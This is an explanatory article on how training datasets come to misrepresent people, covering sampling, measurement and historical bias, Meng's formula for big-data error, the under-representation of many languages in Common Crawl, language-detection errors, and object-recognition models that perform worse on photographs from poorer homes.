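# Sources of bias in machine-learning training data: sampling, developer assumptions and proxy metrics

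## How a training dataset comes to misrepresent people

In machine learning, a program called a model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that a programmer writes. These examples make up the training dataset. For a model that sorts loan applications, the dataset might hold a thousand past applications, each with the applicant's income, debts and occupation, and a label, which is the answer the model learns to predict. In this case, the label records whether the applicant repaid the loan. Training adjusts the model to bring its predictions as close to the labels as possible, on average. A lender then uses the model on people who are not in the dataset, and how well it works for them depends heavily on how closely the people in the dataset resemble them.

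Bias in training data is a systematic gap between what a dataset shows and what is true of the people or things it represents. Adding more data tends to cancel out random mistakes but not this gap. Bias can make a model work less well for some groups than for others, or treat some groups worse. Much of it comes from sampling that leaves some people out or includes too few of them. Some comes from developers' assumptions about who will use a system and what counts as normal. Bias can also come from proxies, the more convenient measures that developers often record when the quantity they care about is hard to observe. A proxy may track that quantity well for one group and badly for another.

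### From a population to a file

Every dataset starts from a target population, the people or situations on which someone will use the model. Developers rarely have a list of these people, so they have to make assumptions about who they are. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, follow a loan-approval system from start to finish. The team could define the target population as everyone who lives in the state, everyone who has applied for a loan before, or everyone with a credit card. Data that represent Boston well may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later.

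The data also depend on whom the collectors can reach. In Boston, volunteers used a smartphone app, Street Bump, to record road conditions as they drove. Poor people may be under-represented among such volunteers, and bad roads in poor neighbourhoods could then enter the data less often and get fewer repairs, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The city aims to correct for this bias, which can arise without anyone deciding to leave people out. The sampling method may also favour some of the people within reach. For example, researchers modelling an infectious disease may care about all adults but have records only for those ill enough to come in for tests.

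Someone chooses what to record about each person in the sample. The loan team might record debt history, number of credit cards and income, and leave out whatever is hard to collect. Labels cause problems too. A repayment record exists only for people whom some lender approved, so applicants whom every lender rejected have no such label. Other labels are judgements. Some come from annotators, who are people paid or asked to label or rate examples. Others, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a manager's rating of a job candidate, are made by professionals in the course of their work.

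Developers then clean the data. They may group detailed occupations into broad categories, or fill in missing credit histories with estimates. If they delete incomplete records instead, they are likely to remove people with short credit histories first. A filter for web text may discard whole pages.

The last step is to score the model. Of a thousand records, Suresh and Guttag's loan team might use 600 to train the model, 100 to choose between versions of it, and 300 to test it. Because all thousand records come from the same collection process, the test set has the same gaps as the training set, and a model can score well on it while failing people missing from both. Developers also use benchmarks, fixed tests for scoring and comparing models, which have their own target populations and omissions.

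Sampling problems arise mainly in reaching people, selecting them and filtering the records. Developers' assumptions affect how they define the target population, what they record, whom they ask for labels and what they discard. Proxy metrics are introduced during recording, labelling and scoring. Very little of this is visible in the finished file, so researchers have proposed the datasheet, a structured document in which a dataset's makers state why, how and from whom they collected the data, and what others should use it for.

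### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag sort the ways in which this process can go wrong by the stage at which each arises.

| Source of harm | Stage | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world before collection | The data are accurate, but the world they describe leads to a harmful model |
| Representation bias | Defining and sampling the population | Some part of the target population is missing from the data or too rare in it |
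| Measurement bias | Recording and labelling | The recorded quantity differs from the intended one, and differs more for some groups |
| Aggregation bias | Building the model | One model covers groups for whom the same input means different things |
| Learning bias | Building the model | A design choice widens the gaps in performance |
| Evaluation bias | Testing | The benchmark does not represent the people on whom the model will work |
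| Deployment bias | Use | People use the model for a task other than the one its builders had in mind |

Historical, representation and measurement bias concern the training data, while evaluation bias concerns the data developers use for testing. This list is one of several. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends it to nine biases and lists labelling bias separately, whereas Suresh and Guttag count annotators' errors as measurement bias. Suresh and Guttag also acknowledge that their categories overlap.

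Representation bias and measurement bias need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves because the problem was representation bias. A colleague has a model that predicts which job applicants are suitable, and it rarely picks women. He also adds many more women to his data, but his model doesn't improve. Counting the women in each dataset would not have revealed this difference, because his problem was measurement bias. His labels are ratings by human assessors, and the new ratings are biased in the same way as the old ones.

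### Why a small group counts for little in training

Representation bias can occur even when the sampling is perfect. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, a population in which 5 percent might be pregnant. Even if the sample matches that share, the model will probably be less reliable for pregnant people because it has less data on them to learn from.

There is a second reason, which lies in what training minimises. Loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, and standard training makes the average loss over all examples as small as possible. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write this average as a sum over groups, each group's loss multiplied by its share. With one group at 95 percent and another at 5:

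total loss = 0.95 × (majority's loss) + 0.05 × (minority's loss)

If 95 percent of the training examples come from the majority and 5 percent from the minority, a change to the model that lowers the majority's loss by one point and raises the minority's by ten reduces the average loss by 0.45 points (0.95 minus 0.5). Training would therefore adopt the change, and would do so as long as the minority's loss rose by less than 19 points (0.95 divided by 0.05). This harm results from weighting each group by its size when their interests conflict, and requires no hostility toward the minority.

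Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used the term representation disparity for high overall accuracy combined with low accuracy for a minority. They also showed how retraining can widen the disparity. People stop using a speech recogniser that keeps getting their words wrong, their speech drops out of the next round of training data, and the next model may serve them worse. In one simulation, two groups of equal size began with similar, high accuracy, and users left in proportion to the errors they met. Chance fluctuations gave one group a slight disadvantage, and after 500 rounds of retraining almost none of its members remained.

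One remedy is to weight the training examples differently. Developers can multiply the loss on a rare group's examples until the group counts for its share of the population, or they can minimise the loss of the worst-served group instead of the average loss. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the second method to language models, grouping problems by difficulty, because frequent or easy problems can dominate the average there too. But reweighting cannot add information that the data lack. If only forty people represent a group, heavy weights also magnify whatever is peculiar to those forty. Rolf and colleagues found that reweighting can help, though improving the dataset's composition helps more.

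In the model that Rolf and colleagues fit to their experiments, a group's error has one part that shrinks with the number of examples from that group, one that shrinks with the size of the whole dataset, and one that no amount of data removes. The hundredth example from a small group reduces error more than the ten-thousandth from a large one. So when examples from each group are equally informative, the minority makes up a larger share of the dataset with the lowest overall error than it does of the population. If the first part of the error halves whenever a group's examples double, a 5 percent minority should make up nearly a fifth of the dataset.

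Later evidence suggests that increasing a group's share of the training data does not always improve a model's performance on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took partly trained models and trained them further on datasets of fixed size, varying one group's share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. A skin-lesion model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source if the further training had included none of them, but a chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether the further training used only such patients or none. Neither a group's rarity in the earlier data nor the model's poor performance on it reliably predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share. Alloula and colleagues argue that the effect depends on how far apart the model's internal representations of the groups are, because what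 the model learns from one group carries over to another that it already represents similarly. The earlier training used a random part of the original data, so the experiments are not evidence that a group can be absent from the start without harming performance on it. They do show that a group's low share is a reason to measure the model's performance on that group, but does not determine the result.

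### Why size does not cure skew

It is tempting to think that a large enough dataset will come right by itself. The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact account of why it often does not. Take the average of some quantity over the people in a dataset, and compare it with the average over the whole population. The difference is always

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

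where f is the fraction of the population in the dataset and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the quantity varies from person to person. The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between being in the dataset and the quantity itself. If supporters of a candidate are slightly less willing than others to answer a survey, ρ is slightly negative. The formula involves no assumption about how the data came about; it is algebra, and it holds whenever the recorded values are correct.

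Meng's example comes from the 2016 US presidential election. Suppose 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, report how they will vote, and the true split is even. Suppose also that ρ has a size of 0.005, roughly what he estimated from a large election survey for people reporting a vote for Donald Trump. With f at 0.01, the middle factor is the square root of 99, or about 9.95, and the even split makes σ 0.5. The error is then 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, which is the typical error of a simple random sample of only 400 people. The usual formula for the margin of error, which assumes random sampling, would give less than a tenth of a point for the 2.3 million answers.

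Random sampling avoids this because it keeps the correlation ρ extremely close to zero, at around one divided by the square root of the population. For the roughly 140 million people who voted in 2016, that is 0.000084. A correlation of 0.005 is about sixty times as large. Covering much more of the population doesn't fix the estimate either. With half of all eligible voters in the data and a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size is again no more than 400.

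Official counts of COVID-19 vaccinations gave researchers a rare chance to measure bias in large surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey that drew about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users. By May 2021, the survey overstated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points, making its estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of ten people. A poll of about 1,000 people, whose organisers supplied tablets and internet access to panel members without them, tracked the official figure well. Education explained part of the Facebook survey's error. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the survey underrepresented them by nearly 20 percentage points even after statistical adjustments.

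The survey's designers, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), accepted the overestimate in *Big data, big problems*, but replied that they had built the survey to detect changes over time and differences between places, for which a steady bias does little harm. They calculated that it could rank the states by vaccination rate as well as a random sample of thousands. They also pointed out that ρ reflects false answers as well as skewed sampling, so a large value does not show which is responsible. Their argument about the survey's purpose is sound, but it depends on the bias staying steady, and at the national level it did not. Bradley and colleagues found that the error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 by mid-May.

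Meng's formula concerns averages, and he set aside the harder problem of predictions about individuals, so it does not give the error of a trained model. It does apply exactly to a finished model's test score, which is the average of the model's error on each person in the test set. If the people on whom a model fails are less likely to be in the test data, the score will make the model look better than it is, and a larger test set collected the same way will only make that score seem more precise.

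### When the recorded quantity is not the intended one

Measurement bias can be written in the same spirit:

recorded value = true value + an error that depends on the group

Suresh and Guttag give the case of a company that judges factory workers by the number of mistakes its inspectors observe, but inspects one site more strictly than another. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose workers at both sites make ten mistakes a month, and inspectors catch nine at the first site and five at the second. The record misses one mistake at the first site and five at the second, so the first site looks nearly twice as careless. If inspectors had missed five at both, the counts would be wrong but the comparison would be fair. With more months of records, the averages would only settle more firmly on nine and five. The company may also respond by watching the first site more closely, which would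 widen the difference.

Here, observed mistakes are a proxy for the quality of work. Most proxies exist for good reasons. Lenders can't measure creditworthiness directly, so they use a credit score, and health systems have used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's need for it. Besides uneven monitoring, Suresh and Guttag describe two ways proxies fail. A proxy may be too simple, as when a college measures a student's success by grade average alone. Or its accuracy may vary between groups, as when a diagnosis is used as a proxy for having a condition, and doctors miss that condition more often in some groups of patients.

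This kind of bias is hard to catch with ordinary tests because the test labels contain the same error as the training labels. A model that reproduced the inspectors' counts exactly would get a perfect score. Fairness checks that compare a model's error rates between groups usually rely on those labels too. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that an algorithm can satisfy such criteria and still predict the wrong quantity. To find the error, someone has to compare the proxy with another measure of the quantity it stands for.

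### Accurate records of an unjust world

Historical bias can remain even when the sampling is perfect and every value is correct. Suresh and Guttag give the example of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words according to how people use them in large bodies of text. In embeddings built from news, web pages and Wikipedia, "nurse" is close to words for women and "engineer" is close to words for men. These associations exist in the texts and, to a degree, in the labour market. A system that uses these embeddings to screen job applications can put women who apply for engineering jobs at a disadvantage.

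Historical bias does not fit easily into the definition of bias as a gap between data and truth, because the data match the world. The gap is between the world as it is and as it ought to be. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as occurring when a variable that matters for the task depends on a sensitive characteristic, such as sex or race, and in principle should not. Statistics can establish that the dependence exists, but whether it should exist is a moral and political question on which people may disagree.

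A representative sample is therefore no safeguard, because it reproduces the pattern in its true proportions. Suresh and Guttag suggest that developers may sometimes do better to over- or under-sample on purpose, so that the training data no longer show the old pattern. This makes the dataset a less accurate description in order to make it a better basis for decisions.

### Whether bias is "a data problem"

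In June 2020, researchers argued publicly about how much of this bias comes from the training data. The argument was prompted by PULSE, a program that turns a pixelated photograph of a face into a sharp one. PULSE generates a new face that would look the same as the original if pixelated, rather than recovering lost detail, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. It produced a white man's face from a pixelated picture of Barack Obama.

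Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer then at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said the network behind PULSE had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness in AI, answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The Gradient, an online AI magazine, collected the exchange. LeCun replied that he had meant only this case, and listed five general causes of bias: the data, the features (the input quantities a model uses), the model's architecture, the objective it minimises and the way people deploy it. He still held that data had become the main cause, because modern networks learn features that engineers once designed by hand. He thought the most efficient remedy was to equalise how often each category appears during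 training, though another researcher pointed out that this is also a choice about the algorithm.

Gebru's objection went beyond algorithms. In a tutorial that VentureBeat quoted, she said that fairness is "not just about data sets, and it's not just about math" but also about society. Suresh and Guttag, who cite the dispute, criticize LeCun's sentence mainly for treating data as a fixed object, separate from the human choices that produced it, and less for being false.

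The best evidence that data alone do not explain bias comes from experiments that change the model but keep the data the same. *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (Hooker, 2021) describes several. Engineers often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Hooker and her colleagues found that compression preserves performance on the most frequent features but disproportionately reduces accuracy for groups that are rare in the data. Techniques that stop a model from revealing individual training records reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned faces and for writers of African-American English than for others. Ending training early matters too, because models learn rare and difficult patterns late. Hooker adds that to repair a dataset, developers must know in advance which characteristics matter and have reliable labels for them, and they seldom have both. The belief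 that bias is a dataset problem also lets model designers treat it as someone else's responsibility.

These experiments refute the claim that a model merely passes on what is in its data. They do not make the data secondary, because in nearly all of them the groups that suffer were already poorly represented in the dataset. In the 95/5 example, too, the harm requires both the dataset's unequal shares and the developers' decision to minimise a plain average. LeCun was probably right about what made PULSE's faces white, and Gebru was right that the explanation does not generalise. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) examines COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, and reports that the data were representative but carried the inequalities of the justice system. Better sampling would not have removed that bias, and the model added to it.

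## Web text and unequal internet access: Common Crawl

A language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web. The model's target population may be anyone in the world, but the corpus holds only text that people have published online and that a crawler, a program that finds and saves web pages, has reached. Both steps leave people out, some groups much more than others.

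### Who is online, and who publishes

The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimated in November 2026 that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion do not (ITU, 2026). In high-income countries 93 percent of people are online, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries. The gap is smaller between urban and rural areas (82 and 63 percent) and smaller still between men and women (79 and 74 percent). About 97 percent of people live within reach of at least a 3G network, so most people who are offline have a signal but lack something else, such as money or digital skills. A mobile data plan costs 6.1 percent of average income in the typical least developed country, compared with 1.2 percent in the typical country worldwide.

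These figures count anyone who goes online, including people who only watch videos or send messages, but a crawler needs public pages of text. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, note that private messages on apps such as WhatsApp contribute nothing to a model's training, so people can use a language constantly on their phones while it barely appears in the data.

Bengali has about 285 million speakers, roughly 3.5 percent of the world's population, but accounts for less than 0.5 percent of web content, according to Roy and Roy (2026) in *Structural Silence*. They argue that this gap is mainly due to the economics of producing content and a lack of investment in Bengali material, rather than to limited internet access. A rough calculation supports their argument. About 47 percent of people in Bangladesh used the internet at the end of 2024. If Bengali speakers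 everywhere went online at that rate, they would make up about 2 percent of the world's internet users, at least four times their language's share of web content. Access still affects which Bengali speakers can publish, since 36.5 percent of people in rural Bangladesh are online, compared with 71.4 percent in its towns and cities.

### How a page gets into the archive

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that publishes a new public archive of web pages about once a month. Its November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages. Stefan Baack called Common Crawl "the largest source for generative AI training data" in the title of a 2024 study. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris (2026) lists nine open corpora that developers built from it and says that the web portions of GPT, Llama and other well-known models are also based on it.

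A crawl begins with a list of seed addresses. The crawler downloads those pages, collects the links on them, follows some of the links and repeats the process. In one description of its method, Common Crawl started from the homepages of the "top 60 million hosts and domains", along with smaller random samples of other pages, and went no more than six links outward. Which sites count as "top" depends on who links to them. One ranking that Common Crawl publishes uses a measure called harmonic centrality:

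score of a site = sum, over all other sites, of 1 / (number of links on the shortest path from that site to this one)

A site that links directly adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds a half, and a site with no path adds nothing. Suppose only two local blogs link to a village newspaper and nobody links to the blogs. The newspaper scores 2, however many people read it. A site with direct links from a thousand others scores at least 1,000. This kind of ranking suits a crawler that can fetch only a small part of the web, because well-linked pages are less likely to be spam. But it favours communities that already have many websites linking to one another. The crawler will miss a site entirely if the site is not among the seeds and no page the crawler visits links to it.

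Common Crawl partly offsets this by adding about two million addresses of pages in 130 less-represented languages to the list where its crawler starts. It also warns that highly ranked domains tend to be under-represented, because the crawler obeys the robots.txt files that site owners use to refuse crawling and tries not to overload their servers.

Each crawl is still a small selection of the web. The August 2026 crawl took pages from 33.1 million registered domains (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026), while Common Crawl's map of links for June to August contains 119.7 million. Developers often filter the archive heavily before training on it, and Paris points out that filtering cannot recover pages the crawler never fetched.

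### The languages in the crawl

Common Crawl publishes statistics on each crawl's languages, counting pages by main language as identified by a program called Compact Language Detector 2 (CLD2). Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, give the shares for the March 2026 crawl alongside estimates of how many people speak each language, including as a second language. The last column of this table combines their figures with the crawl's total of 1.97 billion pages.

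| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Pages per 1,000 speakers (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06 | 540 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 870 |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 4.99 | 90 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 | 160 |
| Polish | 40 | 2.04 | 1,000 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 35 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 11 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 2,000 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 2 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 | 5 |

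English has by far the most pages, but it has fewer pages per speaker than German, Polish and Icelandic. Tamil has about 230 times as many speakers as Icelandic but only 1.3 times as many pages. Burkert and colleagues do not cover Hindi. *Chitrakshara* (2026), which describes a dataset of Indian languages, puts Hindi at about 0.2 percent of Common Crawl, although its authors used crawls from 2013 to 2023.

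A language's share of the data does not directly measure how many of its speakers are represented. Burkert and colleagues explain Tagalog's tiny share partly by the dominance of English on the Philippine internet, so many Filipinos may be represented through English text. English's share also includes some pages written by people for whom it is a second language.

Estimates of the web's languages disagree so widely that it is hard to say how much of this imbalance comes from the web itself and how much from the crawl. W3Techs, which counts websites, put English at 49.5 percent in August 2026. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, puts it at about 20 percent, with Chinese at 19 percent and Hindi at 3.8 percent. The figures differ partly because OBDILCI counts language versions, so a site in five languages counts five times. It estimates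 that 15 percent of websites are multilingual. Some of its figures are themselves estimates. If OBDILCI is roughly right, Common Crawl greatly under-represents even the Hindi that is on the web. If W3Techs is closer, the crawl may hold a smaller share of English than the web does. Either way, English's share of the archive is far larger than its share of the world's speakers. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English accounted for 42.1 percent of pages in an earlier crawl but 18.5 percent of speakers, while Arabic accounted for 0.7 percent of pages and 4.1 percent of speakers.

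### When software misidentifies a language

All the crawl's language figures depend on software that estimates each page's language. For rare languages, even a very accurate detector can produce mostly wrong labels. In the March 2026 crawl, Fijian's published share of 0.0001 percent comes to about 2,000 pages, against some 800 million in English. If those 2,000 pages really are Fijian, and a detector mislabels one English page in 100,000 as Fijian, it would add 8,000 English pages. A training corpus built from every page labeled Fijian would then be four-fifths English.

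Such errors reach training data. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 audit in which Kreutzer and colleagues found inaccurate automatic language labels in many large datasets, with harmful effects on the models trained on them. To measure the problem on ordinary web text, the CommonLID team asked volunteers, mostly language researchers, to mark which parts of web pages were in languages they knew. The resulting test contains about 373,000 lines in 109 languages and varieties.

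They scored eight detectors with F1, a measure that is high only if a detector finds most of a language's text and rarely mislabels other text as that language. CLD2, the detector used for Common Crawl's statistics, averaged 79.3 out of 100 on the 68 test languages it supports, but 49.5 across all 109 because it scores zero on languages it cannot recognise. GlotLID, which supports many more languages, scored 96.5 on professionally translated text but 68.6 on the web lines, though the two tests cover different sets of languages. Its training data for many small languages are mostly Bible translations, which poorly represent the language of forum posts and shop listings.

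CommonLID probably makes detection look easier than it is. Its makers could not ask volunteers to search random web pages for a rare language, so they used existing detectors to choose the pages. Text that every detector misses was therefore unlikely to get into the test. Burkert and colleagues expect that CLD2 undercounts languages with non-Latin scripts, including Khmer, Tigrinya and Assamese. The small shares in the official statistics are therefore rough, and some may be too low.

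### Two audits of who is missing

A page's language is weak evidence of where it comes from, since English pages may come from Jamaica, India or Britain. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a country or territory to each of 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large corpora filtered from Common Crawl. Their program uses only a document's web address. It checks the address for signs such as a country ending or a language-and-region code, and looks up the site in a table of regions inferred from earlier crawls. They found that some regions had more than a hundred times as much text as others.

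The program could assign a region to only 25.6 percent of the documents, and with high confidence to only 7.7 percent. The unassigned documents are unlikely to be a random sample. In its March 2025 crawl, Common Crawl recorded 55 percent of addresses under generic endings such as .com, which belong to no country. The largest group in the audit is English text from Britain, with 1.33 billion documents. It probably outnumbers American text because British sites often use a national ending and American sites seldom do.

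The labels also often conflict with other evidence of location. In a sample of addresses that the program had labelled with high confidence, the label matched the server's location 22 percent of the time and the region stated in the page's code 41 percent of the time. A mismatch doesn't prove the label wrong, because a Kenyan newspaper may use a server in Ireland, but Al Ghussin and colleagues still recommend against treating the labels as evidence of where authors live. Labelling errors alone could produce a hundredfold gap only if the program recognised pages from some regions about a hundred times as often as pages from others. The unevenness is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the filters that produced FineWeb may account for some of it.

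Such counts can easily mislead. An earlier version of the audit used only about a fiftieth of the English text, and the Caribbean seemed to be entirely missing from the corpus until all the English was included. In 34 percent of the combinations of language and region that the team studied closely, more than half of the documents came from a single website. In a few combinations, all the documents came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations, so even a sizeable number of documents may contain almost nothing that local people wrote.

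Khanna and Li scored 7,613 languages on vitality and digitality. Vitality combines a language's number of first-language speakers with a rating of how well it is passing to the next generation, while digitality combines measures of its presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia and other collections. They call languages with high vitality and low digitality Invisible Giants. They count about 2,000 of these, or 27 percent of all languages, and describe them as languages "with millions of speakers".

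That description does not follow from their method, which divides languages at the median of each score and sets no minimum number of speakers. A language with a few thousand speakers can have high vitality if children still learn it. If each of the 2,000 languages had at least two million first-language speakers, together they would have at least four billion, about half of humanity. Khanna and Li write elsewhere that the languages are "collectively spoken by millions", a much weaker claim. The category sizes are also inconsistent with a median split. Strongholds, which score high on both measures, make up 33 percent of languages, so 60 percent would have above-median vitality, when no more than half can.

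Digitality depends partly on counts of web pages, which Khanna and Li made with two automatic language detectors. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that many popular detectors support no more than about 200 languages. Most of the 7,613 languages would therefore have scored close to zero on that part of the measure, however much text they had on the web, so the figure of 2,000 is not a reliable count of large languages missing from the data. Individual cases are more convincing. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but, according to Khanna and Li, very little presence on the platforms that matter most for training, whereas Icelandic, with around 320,000 speakers, has a great deal.

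### What the imbalance does to models

Burkert and colleagues at the language-services company RWS published results for 53 models in August 2026. In one test, a model translates an English text into another language and then back into English. Three AI judges from different companies compare the two English versions for lost or altered meaning. Across 29 languages, the quality of these round trips correlated strongly with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, with a coefficient of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). An increase from 0.001 to 0.01 percent of the crawl is therefore associated with about the same gain in quality as an increase from 0.1 to 1 percent, so an extra million pages would help a rare language far more than English.

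The correlation does not prove that crawl share causes the difference. Languages with few web pages also tend to have less text of other kinds, and companies give some languages extra attention after pretraining. Burkert and colleagues put Korean and Arabic in their top group for that reason, although each has a smaller share of the crawl than Czech.

Models split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and developers designed many of the standard methods for doing this around the Latin alphabet. In Roy and Roy's example, the error message "list index out of range" takes five tokens in English and thirteen in Bengali. The exact ratio depends on the model, but a model that receives a language in small fragments has to learn more from the same amount of text. Roy and Roy also report a 67-to-1 ratio of English to Bengali training tokens, but this compares two different corpora,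 so it indicates only the rough scale of the gap.

There is good evidence that the gaps are narrowing. Burkert and colleagues found that the penalty for languages with little data shrank with successive model releases. The CommonLID team saw a similar change when it tested two generations of OpenAI's models at identifying languages. GPT-4o scored 89.0 on 76 widely supported languages and 57.3 on a set of African languages, while the newer GPT-5 scored 91.8 and 66.6, which reduced the difference from about 32 points to 25. GlotLID scored 90.6 on the same African languages, so the difference did not arise because they are inherently harder to tell apart.

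One likely reason for the progress is that skills transfer between languages. A model that has learned chemistry mainly from English pages can answer chemistry questions in any language it reads well enough. Alloula and colleagues found similar transfer between groups of patients. A language's share of the data is therefore a poor guide to performance on many tasks. Transfer also inflates scores on some tests. Burkert and colleagues object to benchmarks that translate English exam questions, because a model can answer them from general knowledge without much command of the language.

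To test that command directly, they asked linguists to write sentences that depend on rules English lacks, then had models judge whether each sentence was correct. In one example, models had to detect a wrong case ending on the Finnish word for Thailand. The best model scored only 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the linguists had selected sentences that fooled earlier models, and the difficulty varied by language, so the scores cannot be used to tell which languages are worst served. The benchmark also leaves out the languages most likely to be badly served, because it includes only those with a settled written standard. Kurdish, for example, is excluded because it has two competing standards and two scripts.

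Users' reports suggest that problems remain. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of the 385 whose answers they could classify, 51.9 percent reported a cultural or linguistic mismatch, such as a system that misunderstood their dialect or assumed Western norms. The survey could not include people who had never used AI or had no internet connection to try it with.

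Khanna and Li fear that poor performance will discourage people from using their languages online, creating a feedback loop like the one in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation, but they have no data over time to test this. The narrowing gaps suggest that the loop is not dominant for the languages in Burkert and colleagues' benchmark, but they are not evidence about the thousands of languages that nobody tests.

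### Adding languages to the crawl

Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data had "always been biased towards English content" and announced two remedies. In the Web Languages Project, speakers of other languages submit addresses of websites they know, which Common Crawl adds to its seeds. This directly addresses the weakness of link-based selection, because a person can name a site that no well-known page links to. The second remedy was the volunteer campaign that produced CommonLID. Common Crawl hopes to use its results to train a small classifier to help the crawler recognise and seek out rare languages while it runs.

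By 2025, 67 people had made 266 contributions to the Web Languages Project, and Common Crawl (2025) had added more than 4,700 addresses. That is very few compared with 60 million homepages, but one good address can lead the crawler to a whole site and the sites it links to. A few such sites could make a visible difference for a language with a few thousand pages in the archive, though the effect is likely to be negligible for Bengali or Hindi. The project also depends on volunteers who have an internet connection and know that Common Crawl exists, and it can only find text that someone has already published.

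In *Q2 2026 Update*, Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2026), writes that the dataset should be "representative of the open web". A crawl could fully meet this goal and still contain little from the 2 billion people who are offline, or from the many others who only read and send messages. To represent them, someone would have to pay for new writing, recordings or digitised books, which a crawler cannot produce.

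Common Crawl says that it knew of its bias towards English from its own published statistics, and that this led to the Web Languages Project. The same figures show that Tamil has hardly more pages than Icelandic. But the language table counts only a page's main language, even though CLD2 can detect up to three, and it has no row for the thousands of languages that CLD2 does not recognise. Statistics on web address endings do not show which country a .com site comes from, and nothing in the record shows the wealth or gender of a page's author. More detailed records could fill some of these gaps, but no record of a crawl can describe the pages that the crawler never found or the people who never wrote any. The statistics also cover only the archive, which developers then filter and reweight, and few companies publish the language shares of their final training data.

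## Photographs of household objects from richer and poorer homes

Photographs on the web are as unevenly spread as text. An object-recognition model predicts what a photograph shows, and developers usually train it on pictures that people have posted online, paired with labels such as "soap" or "stove". Image search, photo albums and aids for people with impaired sight all use such models. Household objects are a good test of these models because nearly every home has something to cook on and wash with, but these objects look very different from home to home.

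### Which countries the pictures came from

Many developers have trained models on two free collections of photographs, ImageNet, first released in 2009, and Open Images, released in 2016. Neither gives the country of each photograph, so *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) estimated it from clues such as accompanying text and data attached to web addresses. The paper located about 2 million of the 9 million photographs in Open Images. Of these, 32 percent came from the United States, and 60 percent came from six countries in North America and Europe. In ImageNet, where a smaller share could be located, about 45 percent of those located came from the United States. China and India, the two most populous countries, each supplied only 1 or 2 percent of the located photographs in either collection. The photographs without location clues may differ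 from the rest, but they would have to include a great many Chinese and Indian pictures to make up the shortfall.

Shankar and colleagues also asked people in Hyderabad to find online pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A model trained on ImageNet often labelled these pictures as chain mail, a kind of armour. The test may understate the problem, because the pictures came from web search, which relies partly on image classifiers and may miss the pictures that are hardest to recognise.

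### Commercial services and household income

Two years later, DeVries, Misra and colleagues at Facebook tested whether object recognition gave worse results for people with less money (*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, 2019). They used photographs from Dollar Street, a project that documents everyday life at different income levels. The photographs showed 117 kinds of object in 264 homes across 54 countries, and the data included each household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. The team ran the photographs through five cloud services, from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and a sixth model trained on public data. Each system gave its five best guesses, and human annotators judged whether any of them matched the label.

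All six systems were less accurate on photographs from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10 percent lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems guessed food for a photograph of soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month, and Microsoft's suggested cheese, bread, cake and a sandwich. Most guesses for soap in a British home with an income of $1,890 a month were things found in a bathroom, and IBM's included a soap dispenser.

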